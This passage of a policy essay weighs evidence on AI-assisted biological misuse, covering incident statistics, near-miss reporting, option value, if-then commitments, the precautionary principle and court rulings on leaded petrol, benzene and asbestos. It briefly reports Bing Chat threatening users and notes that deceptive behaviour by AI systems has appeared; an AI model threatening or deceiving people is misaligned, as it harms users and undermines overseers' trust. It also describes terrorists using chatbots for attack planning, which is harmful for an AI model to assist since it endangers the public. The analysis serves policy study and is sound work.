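The rule of three and the Bayesian example both assume that p stays the same from year to year. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption for misuse.

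Most of the last 30 years came before any chatbot could discuss virology usefully. If only the last three years resemble the present, the exact upper bound on the annual probability of an attack is 63%, which rules out only very high probabilities.

Attackers also learn, sometimes from the people trying to stop them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. A long period without attempts may show that terrorists thought such weapons were beyond their abilities, and that belief could change quickly.

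Some years appear to have had no attack only because nobody has discovered it yet. Health officials at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers' poor hygiene, and the attack came to light a year later, when Rajneesh himself accused his followers. The Japanese authorities learned of Aum's biological attacks only after the sarin attack. An analyst counting incidents at the end of 1984 or 1993 would have missed that year's attack.

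Finally, existing safeguards may explain the years without an attack. Laboratories control access to dangerous agents, police infiltrate extremist groups, and AI companies filter biological questions. Those years are therefore evidence about the risk with these measures in place. Citing them as a reason to remove a measure assumes that it did nothing to prevent an attack.

These points make the absence of attacks less reassuring, but they don't make it evidence of danger. Outside observers can't distinguish an undiscovered plot from one that never existed, and a regulator who treats every year without an attack as proof of good safeguards makes that theory impossible to refute.

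### The sceptic's case

Sceptics can fairly say that experts have raised false alarms before. Righetti notes that specialists surveyed by the US senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack over the next five years at 50%. No such catastrophe followed. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens described, 70% of national security specialists said that AI is raising the risk of a bioweapon or soon will. A sceptic may reasonably ask why this judgement should be more reliable than the one in 2005.

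One failed forecast at even odds proves little, since half of such forecasts should fail even when the odds are right. But a 50% chance every five years is about 13% a year, and at that rate there was only a 5% chance of no attack in the 21 years since the survey. If there really was no attack, that is strong evidence against the experts' estimate. But the survey covered chemical weapons, and insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so whether there has been an attack depends on what counts as one.

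The sceptic's second argument is that failed attempts are evidence of real barriers. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) observes that terrorist groups have wanted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but have not managed to create them. Aum's sarin is a lethal exception, but the claim largely holds for biological weapons. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, describes concern that chatbots may lower "long-standing barriers" to attacks with pathogens and toxins, a concern that makes sense only if those barriers have been real.

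The rule of three works for attempts as well as for years. Suppose terrorists had tried 40 times to kill large numbers of people with ricin, a poison from castor beans, and had failed every time. The upper bound on the chance of success would be about 7% per attempt. This is more informative than a yearly figure because it separates how hard the attack is from how seldom anyone tries. But the ricin figure doesn't carry over well to epidemics. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to deliver it to everyone he hopes to kill, whereas an attacker with a contagious virus only has to start an outbreak.

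Terrorists may also have little interest in difficult weapons. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Broekaret and Clarke describe the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. Cars and guns fit that description, and unfortunately chatbots fit it extremely well. Engineered viruses don't, which would explain the years without an attack even if safeguards had no effect.

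These arguments are strong against the view that a biological catastrophe was likely within a few years. They are much weaker against an estimate of 1% a year, which the record cannot distinguish from 0.1%. They also depend on the barriers to an attack remaining as high as they were. Aum's biological programme failed partly because of mistakes that a good adviser might have caught. Whether AI can now give that kind of advice has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the cult's history.

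### Learning from near misses

Nuclear engineers and airlines also have few disasters to learn from, so they study precursor events. Since 1979 the US government has run a programme that calculates the probability that each real incident at a nuclear plant, such as a failed pump, would have led to reactor core damage, given the safety systems that still worked. An incident counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. Adding up the probabilities gives a rough accident rate even when no accidents have occurred. For example, 50 incidents at one in 1,000 each amount to 0.05 expected accidents over the period in which they occurred.

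A precursor is useful only if the right people hear about it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators took about 20 minutes to work out what was wrong. A relief valve also stuck open in 1979 at Three Mile Island, where the operators had not received a clear warning, and part of the core melted. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots, and six weeks later a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and pilots who file them get some protection from penalties.

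In biological misuse, a precursor would be an event in which someone intending mass harm got past at least one real barrier, such as by recruiting a skilled biologist, acquiring a dangerous agent or obtaining substantial technical help. How much a precursor should worry a regulator depends on the barriers that remained. Suppose investigators find two serious attempts a year, and analysts judge that each had a one-in-500 chance of starting an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic would then be about 0.4% a year, not counting undetected plots.

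Precursors could also reveal a change much sooner than epidemics would. If AI raised the number of serious attempts from one a year to seven, police would probably notice within a year or two, whereas at Righetti's higher rate the first epidemic would not come for about 95 years on average. But AI might make each attempt more likely to succeed without making attempts more common. Counting plots would miss that change, so investigators would need to record how far each plot got and what help it had.

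The method is less reliable for attacks than for power stations. Engineers have a diagram of the plant and failure rates for its parts, but an attacker can choose a route that no analyst has thought of, so the one-in-500 figure would rest largely on judgement. The plots that police discover may also be the clumsiest.

The cases Anthropic published in 2026 show what such reports might contain. In one, a researcher was planning experiments on bird flu. The company's filters prevented the use of its stronger models for this work, and it judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help. In another, its Opus 5 model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Both accounts record how much help the model gave, which an analyst needs to know. But without evidence that either scientist meant harm, these cases are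 at most possible precursors.

No law required the company to look for such cases, and the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that it had acted voluntarily. Few governments could do much with the information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

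### Charges and allegations in 2026

The closest thing to a precursor in the year's news is a case in India. In May the National Investigation Agency charged a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men with plotting to poison people in public places with ricin, guided by foreign handlers linked to Islamic State (News On AIR, 2026). Police had arrested the doctor in November 2025, and investigators allege that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory (Deccan Chronicle, *NIA charges three in ISIS bioterror plot*). The case was still before the courts in September, when IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) described a rejected bail application and several unanswered questions. If the allegations are true, the group intended to kill many people and had at least the beginnings of a means to do it.

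In October a US grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had already been convicted over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). That history makes the charge more worrying, but possession alone doesn't establish a plan to use the poison. Neither News On AIR nor Phillips mentioned any use of AI.

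AI turns up more often in plots with conventional weapons. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Indian investigators' allegation that a man accused over the November 2025 car bombing in Delhi misused an AI platform for what officials called "terror engineering".

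Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Jülich that the group used AI enthusiastically, and some said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Its uses of AI remained conventional. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

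Two American cases involve both a chatbot and poison, or the pretence of it. An Ohio man pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials. The Washington Times (2026) reported that nearly 50 of his letters contained white powder that he passed off as poison, sometimes as ricin. He consulted ChatGPT, but the US Department of Justice described him asking about his likely charges, his sentence and life in federal prison. In November a North Carolina man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). His claim is untested and involves one intended victim.

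No court has found in any of these cases that AI helped someone produce a biological agent or toxin. The ricin prosecutions could still provide evidence on this question if investigators disclosed whether the suspects had asked a chatbot for help and whether the help was useful.

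## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Whether a regulator with little evidence should wait for more depends on how much the extra evidence would improve the decision and on what happens while researchers collect it. Economists developed a way to compare these factors in the 1970s for decisions about forests and roads.

### What waiting is worth

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who only compares the expected benefits of the road with those of the forest will build too often, because the city can postpone the road and still build it later, but can't get the old forest back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing wild land. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information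 arrives (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value").

Suppose the developer of the virology model wants to let anyone download it, a step nobody could later undo. The model would save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. As before, there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. The expected harm is therefore 1,000 deaths a year, so release looks like a net gain of 1,000 lives a year, or 10,000 over a decade.

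Suppose a one-year trial would settle whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits, there is a 90% chance of saving 2,000 lives a year for nine years and a 10% chance that the model is never released, so the expected number of lives saved is 16,200. Waiting gives up an expected 1,000 lives in the first year but avoids a 10% chance of losing a net 8,000 lives a year for the following nine. The option value is this avoided expected loss of 7,200 lives.

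| Choice | First year | Next nine years | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow downloads now | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | 0 | 16,200 | 16,200 |
| Offer the model online now, withdraw it if the trial finds danger | 1,000 | 16,200 | 17,200 |

The last row shows why reversibility matters. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off, so it can release the model while running the trial, provided nobody steals the model.

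Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait, and *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's original article on this point. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 10%, allowing downloads immediately would save about 1,200 more lives than waiting.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

The same reasoning can favour delaying a regulation. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) imagines a policy that would end a source of pollution at a one-off cost of $2 billion. On current estimates it would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now. But suppose that in ten years everyone will know whether each ton of pollution does 50% less damage than now expected or 50% more. Waiting is then better by $87 million, because it avoids a 50% chance of spending $2 billion on a minor problem.

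Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollution cleared from the environment half as fast, acting now would be better by $162 million. If the government could recover 90% of the cost by repealing the policy later, acting now would be better by $98 million.

Rules against misuse have effects that are hard to reverse. Companies build systems to comply, laboratories drop projects or move them abroad, and officials and consultants come to benefit from keeping the rule. An expiry date helps by forcing the legislature to reconsider the rule, but it won't bring back a research group that has already left.

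Pindyck also found that widening the range of possible damage without changing the average raised the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million, and that all of the increase came from the low end of the range. Waiting has value because people might learn that they never needed the policy. The possibility that the danger is worse than expected is no reason to wait, so someone who wants to postpone a safeguard should be able to say how likely they are to learn that it is unnecessary.

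### Which evidence is worth waiting for

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the virology example, waiting for a trial that taught the developer nothing would be 1,000 lives worse than releasing at once. Waiting for a trial that caught a dangerous model only half the time would still be better than releasing at once, but by 2,600 lives instead of 6,200. If the trial took more than about four and a half years, the delay would do more harm than the information would prevent.

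By this test, waiting for incident data is close to useless. In the earlier example, a decade without an attack changed the undecided regulator's estimate by only two percentage points. Waiting for an uplift trial is more promising because a trial can finish within a year or so, but developers may replace the model before the results come out. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarising discussions of AI and biology, reported that participants repeatedly raised the problem of testing that lags behind the models. A regulator who insists on trial results for the newest model may never have them, which would leave the default policy in place permanently.

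Waiting for evidence also helps only if the evidence could change the decision. A regulator who has already decided to require or refuse a safeguard, whatever the trial finds, gains nothing by waiting for the results. A simple check is to ask, before the trial starts, which decision each result would lead to.

Some information becomes available only once a project is under way. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. They thought this was unusual for environmental harms, which scientists can generally study without building anything. AI falls between these cases. Researchers can run an uplift trial before release, but they can't observe how real users behave until the model is in use. A limited release to 50 vetted laboratories would be like drilling an exploratory well. It would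 show how much the model helps vaccine research, but much less about how terrorists might use it, because they would not be among the users.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became common around the time of the fight over SB 1047, and many who made them did not oppose all regulation. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample.

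Part of the bias in the evidence arises because AI companies do much of the research and choose what to publish. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about recording dangers in writing, since the documents could be used against them in court. Other evidence is missing for innocent reasons, because some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory and unprecedented ones have left no data.

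Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence.

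They list 15 such goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and protect whistleblowers. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, commission an independent assessment, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United Kingdom and the United States met one each.

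The threshold formula p* = C / (e × L) is misleading for most of these goals. It would reject them because registering a model doesn't stop an attacker, so e is close to zero. The trial in the virology example prevents no attacks either, yet it is worth thousands of lives because it changes what the developer does next. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registration practically negligible, and that seems right, but other process rules can do more harm. An independent assessment that held up the virology model for three months would lead to 500 more deaths if the model turned out to be harmless.

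They also complained that the 2024 article's proposals, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague to act on, and that five of its authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group were more specific. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after release, protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. They observed that fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. For AI, they wanted evidence of marginal risk, which for misuse means uplift.

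The two camps largely agree about producing evidence but differ over what to do about burdensome measures in the meantime. Bommasani's side puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes such a measure. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing one, but say it isn't always reason enough.

### Did the alarm outrun the findings?

A more sceptical group thinks that biology has already shown the danger of regulating too soon. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, described an "about-face" among experts. In 2023 some had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", and a few had called for a ban on openly available language models. By early 2024 the research institute RAND had found that current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, OpenAI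 had found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, and a commission set up by Congress had reached a similar view. ITIF concluded that a ban would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

In Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, also from early 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball complained that prominent papers on the danger cited one another's unsupported claims, and that Anthropic said it had done deeper research but could not share it. He also thought AI models were the wrong thing to regulate, because software spreads easily and someone planning a massacre would not be deterred by a fine for breaking a technical standard. He preferred screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking the customers of automated laboratories, because laboratories and DNA synthesis machines are physical and specialised.

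Both were right about the models of the time. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Senate that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack, and a test of a 2023 model can't refute a forecast about 2026. In December 2024 a review by researchers at several universities and companies still concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, according to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*. Anthropic introduced precautionary safeguards five months later, but neither these nor the trial with novices proved Amodei right. The 2023 warnings went beyond the evidence, as did any claim that the 2024 findings settled the question for later models.

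ITIF's history is a good argument against the ban that some people proposed, which would have been costly and hard to reverse, but not against compulsory testing, because tests corrected the alarm. Ball's argument is harder to answer, since it would hold even if the models were dangerous. But it assumes that the physical barriers would still prevent misuse. If a model helps people past some of those barriers, a regulator needs to know, and has to test the model to find out.

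### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They ask readers to guess the sources of three statements, which come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The statements sound alike, but a regulator can learn very little about AI from the similarity, because people ask for better evidence whether a danger is real or imaginary.

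The bigger problem with the tobacco comparison is that smoking was already killing huge numbers of people by 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that it caused lung cancer. The industry was disputing incident data, which do not exist for a catastrophic attack involving AI. Further delay in 1965 would have steadily improved the evidence while more people died, whereas a regulator would learn almost nothing from another decade without an attack. The case for acting early on AI is therefore stronger because waiting yields less evidence, but weaker because nobody yet knows that there is a harm to prevent. Restrictions meant to prevent an attack could also delay vaccines, which was not a risk with restrictions on cigarettes.

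Tobacco executives also did not tour the world warning that cigarettes might cause a catastrophe. In *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the same case, Hiscott (2025) concedes that some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own products. She suggests, cynically, that they may hope to persuade governments to rely on them for guidance.

The ozone layer is a closer parallel. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it. But that damage built up gradually enough for instruments to detect, while there might be no sign of an engineered epidemic before it began.

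As with tobacco, a company may hold the best evidence about its product and have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, as the proposed ban on open models shows, but the description is fair when the company demanding proof also controls access to it. Disclosure rules directly address that control.

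### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether a danger is near may still agree on what to do if it arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

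In his main example, the capability threshold (he calls it a tripwire) is the ability to advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of a model with this ability could offer it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

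People can support the commitment whether they expect this capability next year or never, because it requires little more than tests until the capability appears and safeguards once it does. The commitment also saves time, since the response is agreed before a test finds the capability.

Evaluators can test only tasks that are easier than the capability that defines the threshold, so failure is reassuring but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once a model seems to be getting close to the threshold. The size of the buffer depends on how long it takes to run the tests and put the safeguards in place. If a test takes three months and the safeguards take nine, the trigger has to come a year before the capability does.

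Waiting for a trigger assumes people can tell how close they are to it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that a risky biological capability is unlikely to appear at a single clear threshold, because the help a model gives varies by degrees. A model that looks safe may also prove more capable once somebody prompts it differently or connects it to other tools. In either case, the trigger may come too late.

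Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has since criticised his own early design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that more than nine months after Anthropic added its precautionary safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He expects to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where the company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

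Karnofsky also describes what happens when a company decides whether its own trigger has been met. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic's policy implied a pause that would have hurt the company badly while its competitors carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier promises, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous.

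*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists warning signs that people in 2020 might have accepted as grounds for a pause, such as deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and argues that most have now appeared without a pause following. The signs were chosen with hindsight and nobody had promised to pause, so this is weaker evidence than a broken commitment. Still, it is plausible that people grow used to a capability as they approach it.

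Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models much better at resisting attempts to extract weapons advice, because staff across the company knew they had to meet a public target. The company kept its commitment when the required response was difficult but manageable, but not when it was to stop. This suggests that the most demanding responses should be required by law, which would bind competitors too, and that an assessor who loses nothing by saying a model has crossed the threshold should decide whether it has.

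Even then, the text has to specify what happens when test results are inconclusive. Changing "if tests show that the model is dangerous" to "if tests cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" moves the burden of proof to the other side. Anthropic introduced its 2025 safeguards under the second wording, and the first would not have required them.

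## What courts and the precautionary principle accept as enough evidence

Regulators argued over wording like this long before there were AI models to test. Much of the argument has been about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a danger before scientists have established that it is real. In a 2002 comparison of American and European regulation, Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers distinguished three rules that go by this name. Someone can consistently accept the mildest rule and reject the other two.

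### Three rules with one name

The mildest rule comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to the virology model, the rule defeats the argument that there is nothing to regulate until somebody uses the model in an attack. But it doesn't require the regulator to act, and a developer could still argue that a particular safeguard costs too much.

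A stronger rule treats uncertainty as a reason to act. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect aren't fully established. Under this rule, the regulator should require some safeguard for the virology model, but the rule doesn't specify which safeguard or how credible the threat has to be.

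The Wingspread group also endorsed the strongest rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. How strict that rule is depends on the standard of proof. If a developer must prove that nobody will ever misuse its model, the rule amounts to a permanent ban, because no developer could prove that. A developer might be able to meet a lower standard, such as showing that the model gives novices little help with harmless stand-in tasks.

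The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Every option, even doing nothing, carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including the precautions it is supposed to recommend. Releasing the virology model might help someone start an epidemic, and withholding it might delay a vaccine against a natural one, so a rule against taking chances with public health prohibits both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only the dangers that come easily to mind. He accepted the Rio rule, which he considered a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm.

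His objection works against any rule that the mere possibility of harm can trigger, so defenders of the principle have narrowed the trigger. Sunstein did so himself in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he supported special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, even when their probabilities can't be reliably estimated. His reasons were partly political, since politicians tend to delay precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits may be decades away. He still wanted regulators to consider a precaution's costs and any catastrophe it might cause.

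In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives three conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which Tokson recommends for AI. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, the other options must carry a realistic possibility of unacceptable outcomes, and people must care little about gains beyond the minimum the safe option guarantees. The last condition is a problem for Tokson because people care a great deal about new medicines. The argument therefore supports safeguards that leave most medical research alone, but not a general ban.

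Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) replies to Sunstein most directly. Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning that the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and that a regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose the rule is to guard against anything that could plausibly cause a million deaths. If withholding the virology model could plausibly delay a vaccine long enough to cause a million deaths, the rule forbids withholding it. The regulator could instead consider vetting users, which might pass the test if vaccine researchers kept their access.

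These replies answer Sunstein, but they make the precautionary principle less distinctive. Once regulators weigh costs and competing dangers, the principle leads to much the same decisions as the threshold formula, and it adds something mainly when nobody can estimate the numbers the formula needs. The principle also needs a test of which threats are plausible. Judges have had to supply one because companies that lose money from a precaution tend to sue.

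### How much evidence of danger

An early case was the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), about leaded petrol. Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years. Makers of the additive argued that the law required proof of actual harm.

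Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. The dispute was about the small amounts that people absorbed from traffic. Good evidence on this was hard to get because people also took in lead from food and old paint. Almost everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically run experiments with toxic doses. EPA had calculations of how much airborne lead would raise the lead in a person's blood to a worrying level. It also had population studies, but some contradicted its position and none had measured what people ate. Two small laboratory experiments accounted for diet, and both found that a significant share of the lead in people's blood came from the air. The agency also had an unproven hypothesis that toddlers were swallowing lead in street dust.

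The judges upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a plague or a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, so a law against endangering people allows action before anyone is hurt. The harm also did not have to be probable, since a small chance of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a small one. The agency could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

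The manufacturers also argued that lead from petrol could be regulated only if it was dangerous "in and of itself". The D.C. Circuit compared this to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen, and held that it was enough for lead from cars to add significantly to a harmful total. People make the same argument about AI when they point out that a chatbot alone can't produce a weapon. On the court's reasoning, the model would still have to provide uplift, but that uplift could be dangerous when combined with the skills and equipment an attacker already had.

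The judges asked only whether EPA's decision to restrict lead in petrol was rational, not whether the evidence required it, and they said they might equally have upheld a decision not to act. They also relied on EPA's own reading of the statute, which American courts have been much less willing to do since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024. Later evidence supported EPA's decision. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third.

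Four years later the Supreme Court demanded stronger evidence. Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a leukaemia risk at such levels. Dow found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. Chance alone would produce a result like this roughly once in 900 such groups. But the three men had probably worked with other carcinogens, and nobody had died of leukaemia among workers who had breathed far more benzene.

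OSHA had not relied on that study. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. Five justices voted to strike down the new limit. Stevens wrote that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that the agency had to find a "significant" risk before it could tighten the rule.

Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion in which Stevens explained what such a finding would take. The agency had the burden of showing that a significant risk was more likely than not. Stevens thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might want to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes. The agency did not have to calculate the exact risk or wait for workers to die. It could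 even lean towards overprotection when interpreting the data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

Whether a risk counts as significant also depends on the period over which it is measured. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to one worker in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. The rule's cost was a stronger objection. By the witness's figures, the recurring costs alone were about $100 million for each death prevented.

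OSHA adopted the same limit in 1987, after workers had waited nine years for it. This time the agency included estimates of the risk, as the court had demanded, which made the argument for the rule stronger.

### How much evidence for the measure

EPA had strong evidence against asbestos when it banned almost all products containing the mineral in 1989. It had spent ten years on the rule and reviewed more than 100 studies. It expected the ban, which would take effect in three stages, to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Judge Jerry Smith (1991) threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, though he did not dispute that asbestos kills.

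The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The act listed the options, from outright bans down to warning labels and record-keeping. Smith held that EPA had to start with the mildest option and explain why each would fail before moving up to a ban. EPA had compared a ban only with no new rules, so it could not rule out that an intermediate measure, such as stricter controls in factories, would have done nearly as well.

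The agency had also refused to work out what would happen when people switched to other materials. Some likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were themselves linked to cancer. An EPA-commissioned study warned that replacement brakes might not be safe on older cars designed for asbestos ones, so a ban could have increased road deaths. Smith wrote that a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

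Smith also objected to the cost. Averaged over the whole rule, the ban cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three quarters of the benefit. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA replied that the ban would bring further benefits after 2000, where its calculations stopped. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that an agency could choose a short period and then use the benefits it had not counted to justify any cost.

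He left standing one part of the ban that matters for new technologies. EPA could still prohibit asbestos products that nobody made any more and uses that nobody had yet invented. The surviving bans, listed in EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, cover flooring felt, a few kinds of paper and board, and all new uses. Bans like these cause little disruption because no one depends on the product. No one depends on an AI model before its release either, which is a reason to test it then and not a year later, when hospitals and laboratories have built it into their work.

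Rothschild (2024) writes that people long regarded the act as a dead letter after EPA's defeat. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency issued a new ban on the only type of asbestos still used in the country. Smith was right that a regulator should compare a ban with milder measures and count the harm from substitutes. But he required so much analysis of every alternative that a ban became almost impossible, even for a substance with a very large number of known victims.

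### When the official experts are not convinced

Pfizer challenged an EU ban on its antibiotic virginiamycin, a precaution that the EU's own scientific committee had declined to support. Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the EU's governments banned four of these drugs, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

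Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the evidence on virginiamycin. A Danish veterinary laboratory had reported that the drug could make bacteria resistant to a whole family of related antibiotics, but conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using that family to treat people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance spread from livestock. Denmark then produced a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee answered that the study contained nothing new.

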